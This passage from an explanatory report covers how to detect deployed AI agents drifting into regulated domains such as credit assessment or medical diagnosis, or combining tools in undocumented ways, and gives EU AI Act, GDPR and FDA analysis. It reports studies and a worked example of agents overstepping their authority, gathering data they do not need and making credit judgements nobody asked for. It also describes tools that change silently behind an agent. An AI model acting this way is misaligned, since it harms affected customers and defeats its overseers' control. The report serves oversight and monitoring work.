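# Detecting when deployed AI agents enter another regulated domain or combine tools in undocumented ways

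## The two events to be detected

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides at run time which tools to call, and in what order, to complete a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, process invoices and maintain computer systems. Before release, someone writes a description of what the agent is for, and the people who approve it rely on that description. Because the agent chooses its own steps, its behaviour can later depart from the description even if nobody changes the software. It may start doing work covered by other rules, such as lending, or combine its tools into a procedure that nobody described or assessed. Detecting these two events means comparing what the agent does with what its documentation covers, soon enough to act on any difference.

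### Agents, tool calls and traces

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on the model directing its own process and use of tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not use the term as a legal category.

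*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, makes a distinction that is useful for detection. It separates agents from systems that follow code paths written in advance. A reviewer can work out every possible order of steps in such a system by reading its code, but can't do this for an agent.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, a payment or an email, and a tool call is the agent's request to run one. The call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The model only writes the request. The software around it runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before writing another request or a final reply.

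The trace is the ordered record of the steps in one run, with their inputs and outputs. Researchers differ on how much to put in it. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) writes a trace as τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), where each call cᵢ pairs a tool name with its arguments, and adds the agent's final reply. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) also keep the output of each step and count calls to the language model as steps. Someone who sees only names and arguments can tell that an agent fetched a payment history, but not what the history contained.

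### Why nobody can list the steps in advance

Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. On one run it might read customer records, query financial databases, look up competitors on the web and email the result, and on another it might do something else. They have seen runs as short as a handful of steps and as long as thousands. The model's output is partly random, and every result it reads changes what it does next, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run.

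Yagubyan measured how much runs of the same task vary. Six models from three developers each performed 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical lists score 1, and the average was 0.87. Tool arguments varied more, averaging 0.69 on a similar scale. Vague requests lowered the averages to 0.79 for tool names and 0.52 for arguments. Over ten runs of a task, each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences. The tasks were short, mostly a few calls, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

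Newer models vary too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, five times on each task, with sampling randomness set to zero wherever the developer allowed it. One of their two test sets simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving the same task. The variation may therefore not disappear as models improve.

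Lassiter and Bent illustrate the same point with a shop's returns agent. On some attempts it confirms that the item has arrived, restocks it and refunds the customer; on others it only issues the refund. New arrangements of familiar tool calls are therefore common, and one alone is weak evidence of trouble.

### A support agent that judges ability to pay

Customer support is one of the commonest uses of agents, and Anthropic lists order histories and refunds among the things such agents handle. Take a retailer whose support agent has six tools: `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `read_payment_history`, `issue_refund`, `offer_payment_plan` and `send_message`. The retailer's documentation describes two workflows, and nothing else:

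- Refund: `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_message`.
- Fraud check: `verify_identity`, `read_payment_history`, `send_message`.

A customer writes that they cannot pay for an order in full this month. The agent runs `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `read_payment_history`, `offer_payment_plan` and `send_message`, and bases the offer on its own judgement of the customer's ability to pay. It has permission for each call, but the combination is new and amounts to a credit assessment, which the EU AI Act treats as a high-risk use.

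This can happen without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority because the extra access looks useful. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Each of the paper's 648 test tasks has a legitimate way to finish and a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. Usually, a realistic remark in a tool's output makes the shortcut seem natural without instructing the agent to take it. In the retailer's case, that remark could be a note on the order about an earlier late payment.

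The most capable of the 13 models, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks, overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. In finance and e-commerce tasks, the rate across all models was about 40%. The agents could usually have avoided overstepping, since at least one run succeeded without it in 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed. The tasks were designed to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates are weak evidence of how often real deployments go wrong, but the results do suggest how they go wrong. The most common fault was collecting too much data, typically in the first half of a run, while agents tended to expand the task itself later. The support agent followed the same order, first reading data it didn't need and then making a new kind of offer.

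### Domain crossing

A domain crossing occurs when an agent's actions or outputs come under rules that did not apply to its documented task. This depends little on how the agent is built. Nannini and colleagues derive an agent's regulatory profile from the domain it works in, the external actions it performs and the people whose rights those actions affect. Their entry for customer service agents is close to the retailer's case. Such an agent normally triggers transparency and data protection duties, but it becomes high-risk if the company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions.

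The run in the example is a credit assessment because of how the agent uses the payment history, and no tool is named for that use. This makes it hard to tell which call takes the agent into the other regulated domain. Reading the history is not enough, because the documented fraud check reads it too. Calling `offer_payment_plan` is not enough either. If the retailer offered the same plan to every customer who asked, the agent could make the same five calls without assessing anyone, though lending rules might still apply to the plan itself.

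### Undocumented composition

An undocumented composition is a sequence or combination of tool calls that the system's documentation neither lists nor covers by a general description, even if the agent has permission for each call. The definition includes permitted calls because most organisations already use permissions as a control, but permissions apply to each call separately. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read a database and send email can leak the database, and that ordinary access control cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of those two permissions.

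Combining tools can also give an agent knowledge that no single call provides. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this to an old problem in database security, in which individually safe queries together reveal protected information. The principle is the same, but the database remedies transfer less well because an agent combines the outputs of quite different tools by reasoning in ordinary language. The support agent does this when it combines the size of an order with a record of past payments to form a view of somebody's finances. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also identifies the threat as sequences of individually authorised calls, without assuming a particular adversary.

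An undocumented combination of tools differs from a compositional policy violation. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks a policy. In the simplest case, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. The agent has still stayed in the domain of buying office supplies, and its documentation may describe exactly this use of its tools. An undocumented combination can also break no policy at all. The limit on detection that Kurady and colleagues describe applies to both. If a single step does not determine a property, no check on that step can find it, however accurate the check.

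How much counts as undocumented depends on how broadly the retailer describes the agent. If the retailer had described it as "helping customers with payment problems", the payment-plan run would arguably fit that description and no longer count as the second event. The credit assessment would remain an issue, and the retailer would have to argue that such a loose phrase made it part of the documented task. Loose documentation therefore prevents alarms about undocumented tool combinations but makes that kind of alarm useless, while very tight documentation turns every harmless variation into an event.

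### Each event without the other

Two variants of the example pull the events apart.

In the first case, a customer asks to pay by invoice. The agent runs the documented fraud check, using the same three tools in the same order, but it reads the payment history for signs that the customer is short of money and refuses the request on that ground. It has entered another regulated domain without using a new tool sequence. Cao and colleagues label this kind of fault "purpose limitation", a term from data protection law, which they apply when an agent uses data or tools for a purpose incompatible with the original task. Their own detector would probably miss this run, because it checks for particular tool names and arguments from the test designers' list of violations, and the agent makes only calls that the fraud check already makes.

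In the second variant, the agent handles an ordinary refund and reads the order twice, perhaps because the first reply was incomplete. The documentation lists one read and has no general clause about repeats, so the sequence is undocumented. The customer gets the refund, and no other rules apply.

Yagubyan's similarity score, applied to these runs, shows that the order of tool names is a poor guide to what a regulator would care about. Each row compares a run with the closest documented workflow.

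| Run | Tool calls | Similarity | Undocumented composition | Domain crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_message` | 1.0 | No | No |
| Refund, order read twice | `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_message` | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Fraud check used to judge solvency | `verify_identity`, `read_payment_history`, `send_message` | 1.0 | No | Yes |
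| Payment plan based on ability to pay | `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `read_payment_history`, `offer_payment_plan`, `send_message` | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 0.7 would flag the payment plan but not the double read, as the retailer wants. No threshold can flag the misused fraud check without also flagging every ordinary refund, because both score 1.0. The tool names can't separate these two cases, so a detector would have to use the text of the message, the contents of the history, or the model's stated reasons if the system keeps them.

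### What any detector needs

A detector of either event needs a baseline, which is a description of expected behaviour, and a record of the run detailed enough to show the departure from it. For the retailer, the baseline would be the two workflows and a statement of what each is for, since the misused fraud check departs only from the purpose. The detector then compares the record with the baseline. Matching sequences literally takes little computation and flags the double read. Deciding whether a message amounts to a judgement of solvency requires some interpretation of its meaning, which leaves more room for error.

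The last requirement is to decide beforehand how to respond to a detection. The retailer could respond to the double read by adding a line to the documentation. For the payment plan, the timing of the check matters. If it runs before `offer_payment_plan`, an employee can review the case first, but if it runs on the next morning's logs, the customer already has the offer.

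## What makes a domain legally different

Two agents built in the same way can fall under very different rules in Europe. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act and subject to many duties, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules. Inspecting the software therefore won't reveal when an agent has entered another regulated domain. The retailer has to know which uses and effects bring in new rules. It also has to know whether each rule depends on what the retailer has written about the agent or on what the agent has done, because a detector needs different evidence in each case.

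### From actions to laws

Nannini and colleagues map nine common kinds of agent to the laws they trigger. They then go through eight European laws and describe, for each, an action that would make it apply to an agent. Five of their cases are these:

| What the agent does | Law that applies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order and logs the conversation | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Names, orders and payment details are personal data |
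| Publishes AI-written reviews | Digital Services Act | The agent works inside an online platform |
| Suggests a ranked list of diagnoses from patient notes | Medical Devices Regulation | Its purpose includes suggesting diagnoses |
| Repairs control systems at an energy utility on its own | NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | The utility is an essential entity |
| Recommends selling an investment on out-of-date data, and the client loses money | Product Liability Directive | A defective output caused the loss |

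To build such a map for a particular agent, they suggest asking whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector. But assessing tools one at a time can miss a credit assessment. In the retailer's case, `offer_payment_plan` might prompt somebody to ask about credit, but `verify_identity`, `read_payment_history` and `send_message` would probably be marked only as "personal data", and the agent needed just those three to turn down the invoice customer.

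### Intended purpose and the high-risk list

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and releases it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A retailer that builds its own support agent on a purchased model will normally be both. The provider's documents are legally important because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

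A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed count, so most work in these areas isn't high-risk. Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, become high-risk by a separate route. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment before release. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

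For the retailer, the relevant entry is point 5(b), which covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act defines neither activity. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May. They describe a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of somebody's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, which may use data such as payment behaviour. The support agent's reasoning about the payment plan fits this description closely.

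The Commission ties point 5(b) to essential private services, which in its reading include loans and credit but exclude premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel. It doesn't mention retail payment plans, but a plan for a refrigerator might be covered while a plan for a games console is not. The provider's only way to avoid 5(b) would be to show that its system serves only non-essential purchases, which a shop that sells both could hardly do. The requirement that the service be essential comes from the heading of point 5 and from a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act. It isn't in the wording of 5(b) itself, so a court might not apply it in the same way.

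Because of the fraud exception, the same data can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how the agent uses it. If the agent searches a payment history for a run of disputed card payments from a new address, it is detecting fraud. If it reads the same history and treats two late payments as a sign that the customer has no money, it is assessing credit.

The retailer would also struggle to rely on the exception once the agent had begun assessing people. The European Commission's draft would limit the exception to systems intended mainly for fraud detection, and a support agent is used mainly for support. The documented fraud check never needed the exception, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. Under the draft, a dedicated fraud detector stays outside point 5(b) even if somebody later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. Oddly, a retailer could therefore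 own a fraud tool that is not high-risk and an agent that becomes high-risk by using the tool's score to judge creditworthiness.

Having an employee review every proposed payment plan may prevent bad decisions, but it would not change the classification either. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not affect a system's purpose. It can help a provider show that the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, which the Act exempts under Article 6(3), but that exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

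### Broad descriptions and linked actions

Two passages in the draft are directly relevant to agents. Under the first, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where the system can perform them and they are reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing contradict it.

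This makes a loose description such as "helping customers with payment problems" riskier for the retailer. The phrase is narrower than the all-purpose presentation the Commission seems to have in mind, but an agent that holds `offer_payment_plan` can obviously be used to decide who gets credit. The whole agent might therefore be high-risk from its first day. A detector would then find no crossing into the credit domain, because the agent would have been there all along.

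The second passage covers systems made of several parts. A provider can't escape classification by splitting a credit assessment into modules that each look harmless. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats the modules as one system. It applies the same principle to agentic systems that work through linked actions, provided the actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". A regulator who followed the draft would therefore assess the five calls in the payment-plan run as a unit, which is a good reason for a detector to do the same. Because the purpose must be "intended", the passage plainly covers a chain that a developer designs, but it is much less clear that it covers one that an agent puts together unprompted.

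These readings are provisional. The European Commission still labels the guidelines a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

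### When a change in behaviour counts as a change to the system

A system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Even a large change isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the initial assessment.

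Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three kinds of change at run time:

- Anticipated adaptation includes choosing among documented tools, using earlier messages in a conversation and looking up documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.
- Continuous learning means that the system updates its model from data it meets in use. This is a candidate for substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
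- Emergent drift includes new patterns of tool use, memory that gradually shifts what the agent does, and an agent that extends its scope by combining the tools it has. They regard this as the hardest case.

The payment plan belongs under emergent drift because the agent widened its scope by combining tools. But the agent also chose those tools from a documented set, as it would in anticipated adaptation. The two categories differ in what the provider foresaw, which a trace doesn't show, so a reviewer has to compare the trace of the payment-plan run with the assessment file.

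One unusual run also may not change "the system", since the next run might follow the documented path. Nannini and colleagues think a provider needs snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies to tell ordinary variation from a real shift.

The definition fits the retailer's agent awkwardly because it refers back to an initial conformity assessment, which only high-risk systems have. The retailer's agent, with its two modest workflows, never went through one, so there is no baseline against which to judge a change. The definition would apply more naturally to a bank's credit-scoring agent that began to draw on customers' support conversations.

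Older product-safety law, from which the Act takes the concept, doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, has a three-point test for software changes, which Nannini and colleagues set out:

1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
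3. Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

If all three conditions hold, whoever made the modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer. The payment-plan run arguably meets the second condition, since a wrong judgement about money can now harm a customer. The first is doubtful because nobody installed an update, and the third probably fails because the retailer released nothing new and the same copy of the agent just behaved differently. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch between one-off product changes and continuous adaptation the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They seem to be right about the retailer's case, because it is hard to name a date on which the product changed.

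### When no person changes the use

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) covers who is responsible for a system that becomes high-risk after release. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

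If the retailer bought its agent from a software vendor and then told the agent to decide who may pay in instalments, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would stop being its provider, but would have to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The vendor would not have these duties if it had clearly stated that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Vendors have a strong incentive to include such a statement, so the retailer may have little to rely on beyond its own records.

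In the running example, nobody gave that instruction. The agent made the credit assessment by itself, and an agent is not a distributor, importer, deployer or third party, so Article 25, read literally, doesn't apply. The intended purpose hasn't changed either, because it is defined by what the provider wrote, which covered only refunds and fraud checks. The European Commission supports this reading in its draft, concluding that a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use cannot be high-risk under that annex. The agent therefore does what point 5(b) is meant to control, but the system isn't classified as high-risk.

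There are two arguments against stopping there. The first is that the provider's materials were broad enough to include credit from the start. This depends on the documents, and it would fail against a retailer that had described two narrow workflows and kept to them. The second is that the retailer adopts the new use by letting it continue, which is more persuasive once the retailer knows about it. A first run can be an accident, but a company that reads an alert about credit decisions and leaves the agent running is in effect choosing to use it for them. Neither the Act nor the draft states this rule, and a court could decide that only a change in the provider's documents counts.

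The second argument does affect how the retailer should respond to an alert. If the retailer simply added the payment plan to the documentation, as it might add a repeated read, it would make credit assessment part of the agent's intended purpose, and that change would make the agent high-risk.

According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. These guidelines may help. The latest amendment to the Act adds the term "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that carry out outside assessments, and this places no duty on anyone who builds or uses an agent.

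### Whether anyone may sell an agent whose drift leaves no trace

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent with untraceable behavioural drift on the EU market. A provider has to show that its system stays within the limits of the conformity assessment. A provider that can't detect departures from those limits, they argue, fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release. They explicitly present this as current law, not a future risk.

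The AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement includes the classification rules and Article 25. So in December 2026 the AI Act does not yet stop anyone from releasing a credit-scoring agent whose drift they cannot trace, although other laws may.

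A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. An agent whose behaviour drifts while its design stays the same therefore seems to remain outside the Act.

The conclusion is much stronger as a forecast for December 2027. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. An agent whose departures do not appear in the logs would clearly fail that requirement.

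The Act does allow for adaptation. Article 3(23) exempts changes the provider foresaw, and Article 43(4) lets a system keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. A provider can't do this by listing every sequence of tools. Nannini and colleagues note that k tools used over n steps allow up to kⁿ paths, which is 7,776 for the retailer's six tools and five steps. The provider could instead describe and test a class of behaviour, for instance that the agent may read an order as often as it needs to before a refund. The allowance therefore covers an agent that varies within described limits. It doesn't help when drift is untraceable, because the provider could not show that the agent had stayed within those limits.

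It is still unclear how much traceability is enough. In the same paper, Nannini and colleagues accept that a provider need not have solved these engineering problems before release, but must have addressed them to the degree the requirements demand. That position is easier to defend than a flat ban. Technical standards are supposed to help define that degree, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management.

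### Data protection applies to each use

The GDPR already covers the retailer's agent, before the rules due in 2027 apply. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on its link to the original purpose, the context of collection, the kind of data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm briefing written after the July amendment, notes that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

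When the customer asked to pay by invoice, the agent used their payment history to decide that they were too poor to trust. The retailer had kept that history for its accounts and for fraud checks. There is some link between these uses, since they all concern payment. But the agent's use looks incompatible with the original purposes, because the customer had no reason to expect that judgement and lost the option they wanted. The payment plan case is less clear, because that customer had raised the subject of money and received an offer that may have helped.

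This rule applies to what happens to the data in each run, whether or not the agent is high-risk or anyone decided to change its purpose. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report its position that an agent's autonomy does not shift responsibility away from the organisation that deploys it. The retailer is therefore responsible under this rule from the first run, which answers the question that Article 25 leaves open.

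The AEPD also asks organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for each user and each processing activity. Without that separation, a note from a fraud check in March could influence a conversation about a payment plan in June, and the reuse would not appear as a call to `read_payment_history`.

It also recommends a rule of thumb that an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking autonomous action affecting people without human oversight. The payment-plan run arguably combines all three, if payment records count as sensitive. So does an ordinary refund, in which the agent reads a stranger's message, opens their order and sends money. The rule is useful for deciding where an employee should be involved, but it doesn't distinguish a credit assessment from routine work.

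### Health information and medical devices in the United States

American medical-device law draws a similar line in a different place. Suppose the retailer also sells blood-pressure monitors in the United States, and a customer asks what the two numbers on the display mean, which the agent explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regard software for general patient education as a medical device. The customer then sends that morning's reading with their age and symptoms, and the agent replies that they have hypertension and names a drug to ask for. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a device under federal law, and the agent is now doing what such software does, perhaps without calling a tool.

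The audience matters as well as the content. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health care professional and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, excludes software that advises patients from this exemption. The same remark about hypertension could therefore qualify if the agent gives it to a doctor with its reasons, but fail to qualify if given to a shopper.

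As in Europe, much depends on a product's intended use, but the FDA can look beyond the company's documents to determine it. FDA regulations define intended use by the objective intent of those responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and the company's knowledge that people use it for something the company doesn't advertise. Knowing that doctors use an authorised device in unapproved ways is not enough by itself. A company could gain such knowledge from an alert about its agent. If a retailer read a report that its agent was diagnosing customers and left it running, the retailer would struggle to argue that diagnosis was never an intended use.

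## Describing what the agent is expected to do

Whether the retailer's agent has strayed into credit decisions depends on both what the agent did and what the retailer documented. Before a detector can compare the two, somebody has to turn the documentation into a baseline that software or a reviewer can check a trace against. There are several ways to build a baseline, each suited to exposing different kinds of change, and a retailer would probably need more than one.

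### An inventory of actions, data, systems and people

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first compliance task is to list the agent's external actions, the data it touches, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. They put this ahead of any analysis of how the agent is built. The retailer's inventory might look like this:

| Tool | What it does | Data | Connected system | People affected |
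|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | Confirms who is writing | Name, email address | Customer accounts | Customer |
| `read_order` | Looks up a purchase | Items, price, delivery address | Order database | Customer, recipient of a gift |
| `read_payment_history` | Looks up past payments | Late and disputed payments | Accounts system | Customer, other cardholders |
| `issue_refund` | Returns money | Amount, card details | Payment provider | Cardholder |
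| `offer_payment_plan` | Lets somebody pay later | Amount, dates | Accounts system | Customer |
| `send_message` | Sends text | Whatever the agent writes | Email | Anyone who receives it |

It is easy to leave people out of the last column. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's email affects its recipient, who may not know that an AI system wrote it. If the agent hands work to other agents, those agents may affect people who don't appear in the first agent's assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, has no method for including these people.

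The inventory should also record what the agent's credentials allow, whatever its instructions say. An agent that summarises email only needs to read the inbox. If its credentials also let it delete messages, the inventory should list deletion, because an instruction in the prompt not to delete anything may not stop the agent.

With this baseline, a detector can detect a seventh tool, a new database or a message to a debt collector, but not the payment-plan run, because every tool, system and person in that run is already in the table. The inventory also goes out of date as soon as a developer connects another tool without adding it to the inventory.

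### A registered purpose and a hash

Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent before it is allowed to run. The record contains the agent's purpose, risk classification, owner and tool configuration, and a cryptographic hash of its definition. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one.

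Before each task, software outside the agent recomputes the hash, compares it with the registered one, and blocks the task if they differ. Anyone who revises the prompt or adds a tool has to register the agent again, which creates a new hash and retires the old version. The same software can reject an agent that has no stated purpose or owner. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, but computing and comparing hashes is routine in software security.

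A hash mismatch shows that the agent's definition changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt causes a mismatch, and so does adding a credit-scoring tool. A matching hash is also weak evidence that the agent is still doing what it is expected to do, since the agent made its credit assessment without anybody editing its definition.

Tools that someone else controls create another gap. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the protocol ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so the company running the tool can change its definition without new approval. The paper proposes saving a hash of the approved definition and asking for approval again whenever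 the definition changes.

Such changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry as of August 2026. In it, 8,900 servers (the programs that supply tools) had more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers. Many of the silent changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a retailer can't use it to look up a tool's earlier definition.

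A tool's behavior can also change while its definition and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and seven of them stopped giving the responses recorded earlier, although the version was fixed. Suppose `read_payment_history` began returning a risk score with the list of payments. The agent could then use the score to judge customers, and the registration hash would still match.

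ProbeID partly solves this problem. When an organisation approves a tool, it saves the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later, it repeats a random selection of those inputs and compares the responses. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks contaminated by substituted tools from 15 of 16 to 9. It always missed two altered tools because none of the saved inputs triggered the difference. It also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying data elsewhere.

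### Labels that an action inherits

Nannini and colleagues outline a scheme that would connect a particular action to a particular law, which neither an inventory nor a hash does. It arranges an agent's work in four levels: a domain contains business processes, a process contains types of decision, and each type of decision contains individual actions. Each lower level inherits legal labels, risk ratings and the names of responsible people from the level above, unless somebody overrides them there.

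For an ordinary refund, the levels might be:

- Domain: customer service, labelled with transparency and data protection duties.
- Process: returns.
- Decision type: whether to approve a refund.
- Action: `issue_refund` for €60 on a particular order.

The refund inherits the two labels from the top of the scheme, so nobody has to assess the €60 payment itself. If the retailer had also described a consumer credit domain, with a decision type for judging ability to pay, an action placed there would inherit the label "high-risk". A detector could then compare an action's labels with those of the documented task and report any new ones. It should also report any action that fits nowhere in the scheme.

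Nannini and colleagues propose combining the inherited labels with information from the run itself. In their example, a credit score close to the approval threshold should receive closer human attention than a clear case, although both belong to the same decision type.

The scheme depends on classifying the action correctly, and `read_payment_history` could belong under either fraud checks or credit assessment. If the retailer's software always files it under fraud, the invoice customer's run gets the fraud labels and appears to have no problem. The scheme is therefore a good way to record the legal consequences once somebody knows which decision the agent is making, but it doesn't identify the decision. The labels also need maintenance, since an amendment to the law can make them wrong.

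### Written procedures

A company can also write down how the agent should do each job. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) calls such a document an agent operating procedure, after the standard operating procedures that firms write for staff. These procedures are usually loose text files. A single step may bundle several actions, any step may use any tool, and teams copy shared parts from one file to another. When a bank introduces a new compliance rule, someone has to find and update every copy by hand, and any they miss will be out of date.

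The same thing could happen on a small scale at the retailer, where both workflows begin with an identity check. If the retailer adds a passcode to the refund procedure but forgets to update the fraud check, a detector will apply an outdated standard to the fraud check.

Shanghooshabad's solution borrows from database design. Each step performs at most one operation outside itself, such as a database query or model call, and declares the information it needs and produces. A shared part is defined once, and other procedures refer to that definition. Each procedure lists the resources it uses, including those of the procedures it calls. When somebody changes a shared part, the system finds every workflow that depends on it so the people responsible can review those workflows before adopting the change.

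Such a procedure is more useful than a fixed sequence because it can contain branches and loops. The refund procedure could include a loop that repeats `read_order` until the reply is complete, and the double read would then follow the procedure. The payment-plan run would still not match, because no procedure leads from the payment history to an offer. Companies without written procedures can try to infer a process model from past traces, but that model describes what the agent has done, which may differ from what it should do.

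Procedures suit work that someone can describe in advance. Shanghooshabad classifies workflows by how much AI they need, from a fixed program that uses no model to a planner that writes new procedures while it runs. A planner's full procedure doesn't exist until the run begins, so nobody can approve it beforehand. At the other extreme, a company that can specify every step may not need an agent.

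### Listing sequences or setting bounds

The most literal baseline is a list of every permitted sequence of tool calls. It fails because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. For an agent with 20 tools, the total for one to five calls, ignoring the arguments, is:

20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420

A reviewer who spent one minute on each sequence of tool calls and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 31 years. One more tool would add 919,885 sequences, and allowing a sixth call would add 64 million.

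Agents rarely keep to one sequence for a task, as Yagubyan's tests showed. If the retailer listed only the sequences it wants, as it did with its two workflows, it would keep getting false alarms about repeated reads and reordered steps. Staff would either add each harmless variant to the list, usually in a hurry, or stop reading the alarms.

The alternative is to describe bounds on the agent's behaviour. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call the behaviour inside such bounds a behavioural envelope. If *T* is the set of all possible traces, the envelope for a specification *S* is

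*E*ₛ = {τ ∈ *T* : Permittedₛ(τ) = 1}

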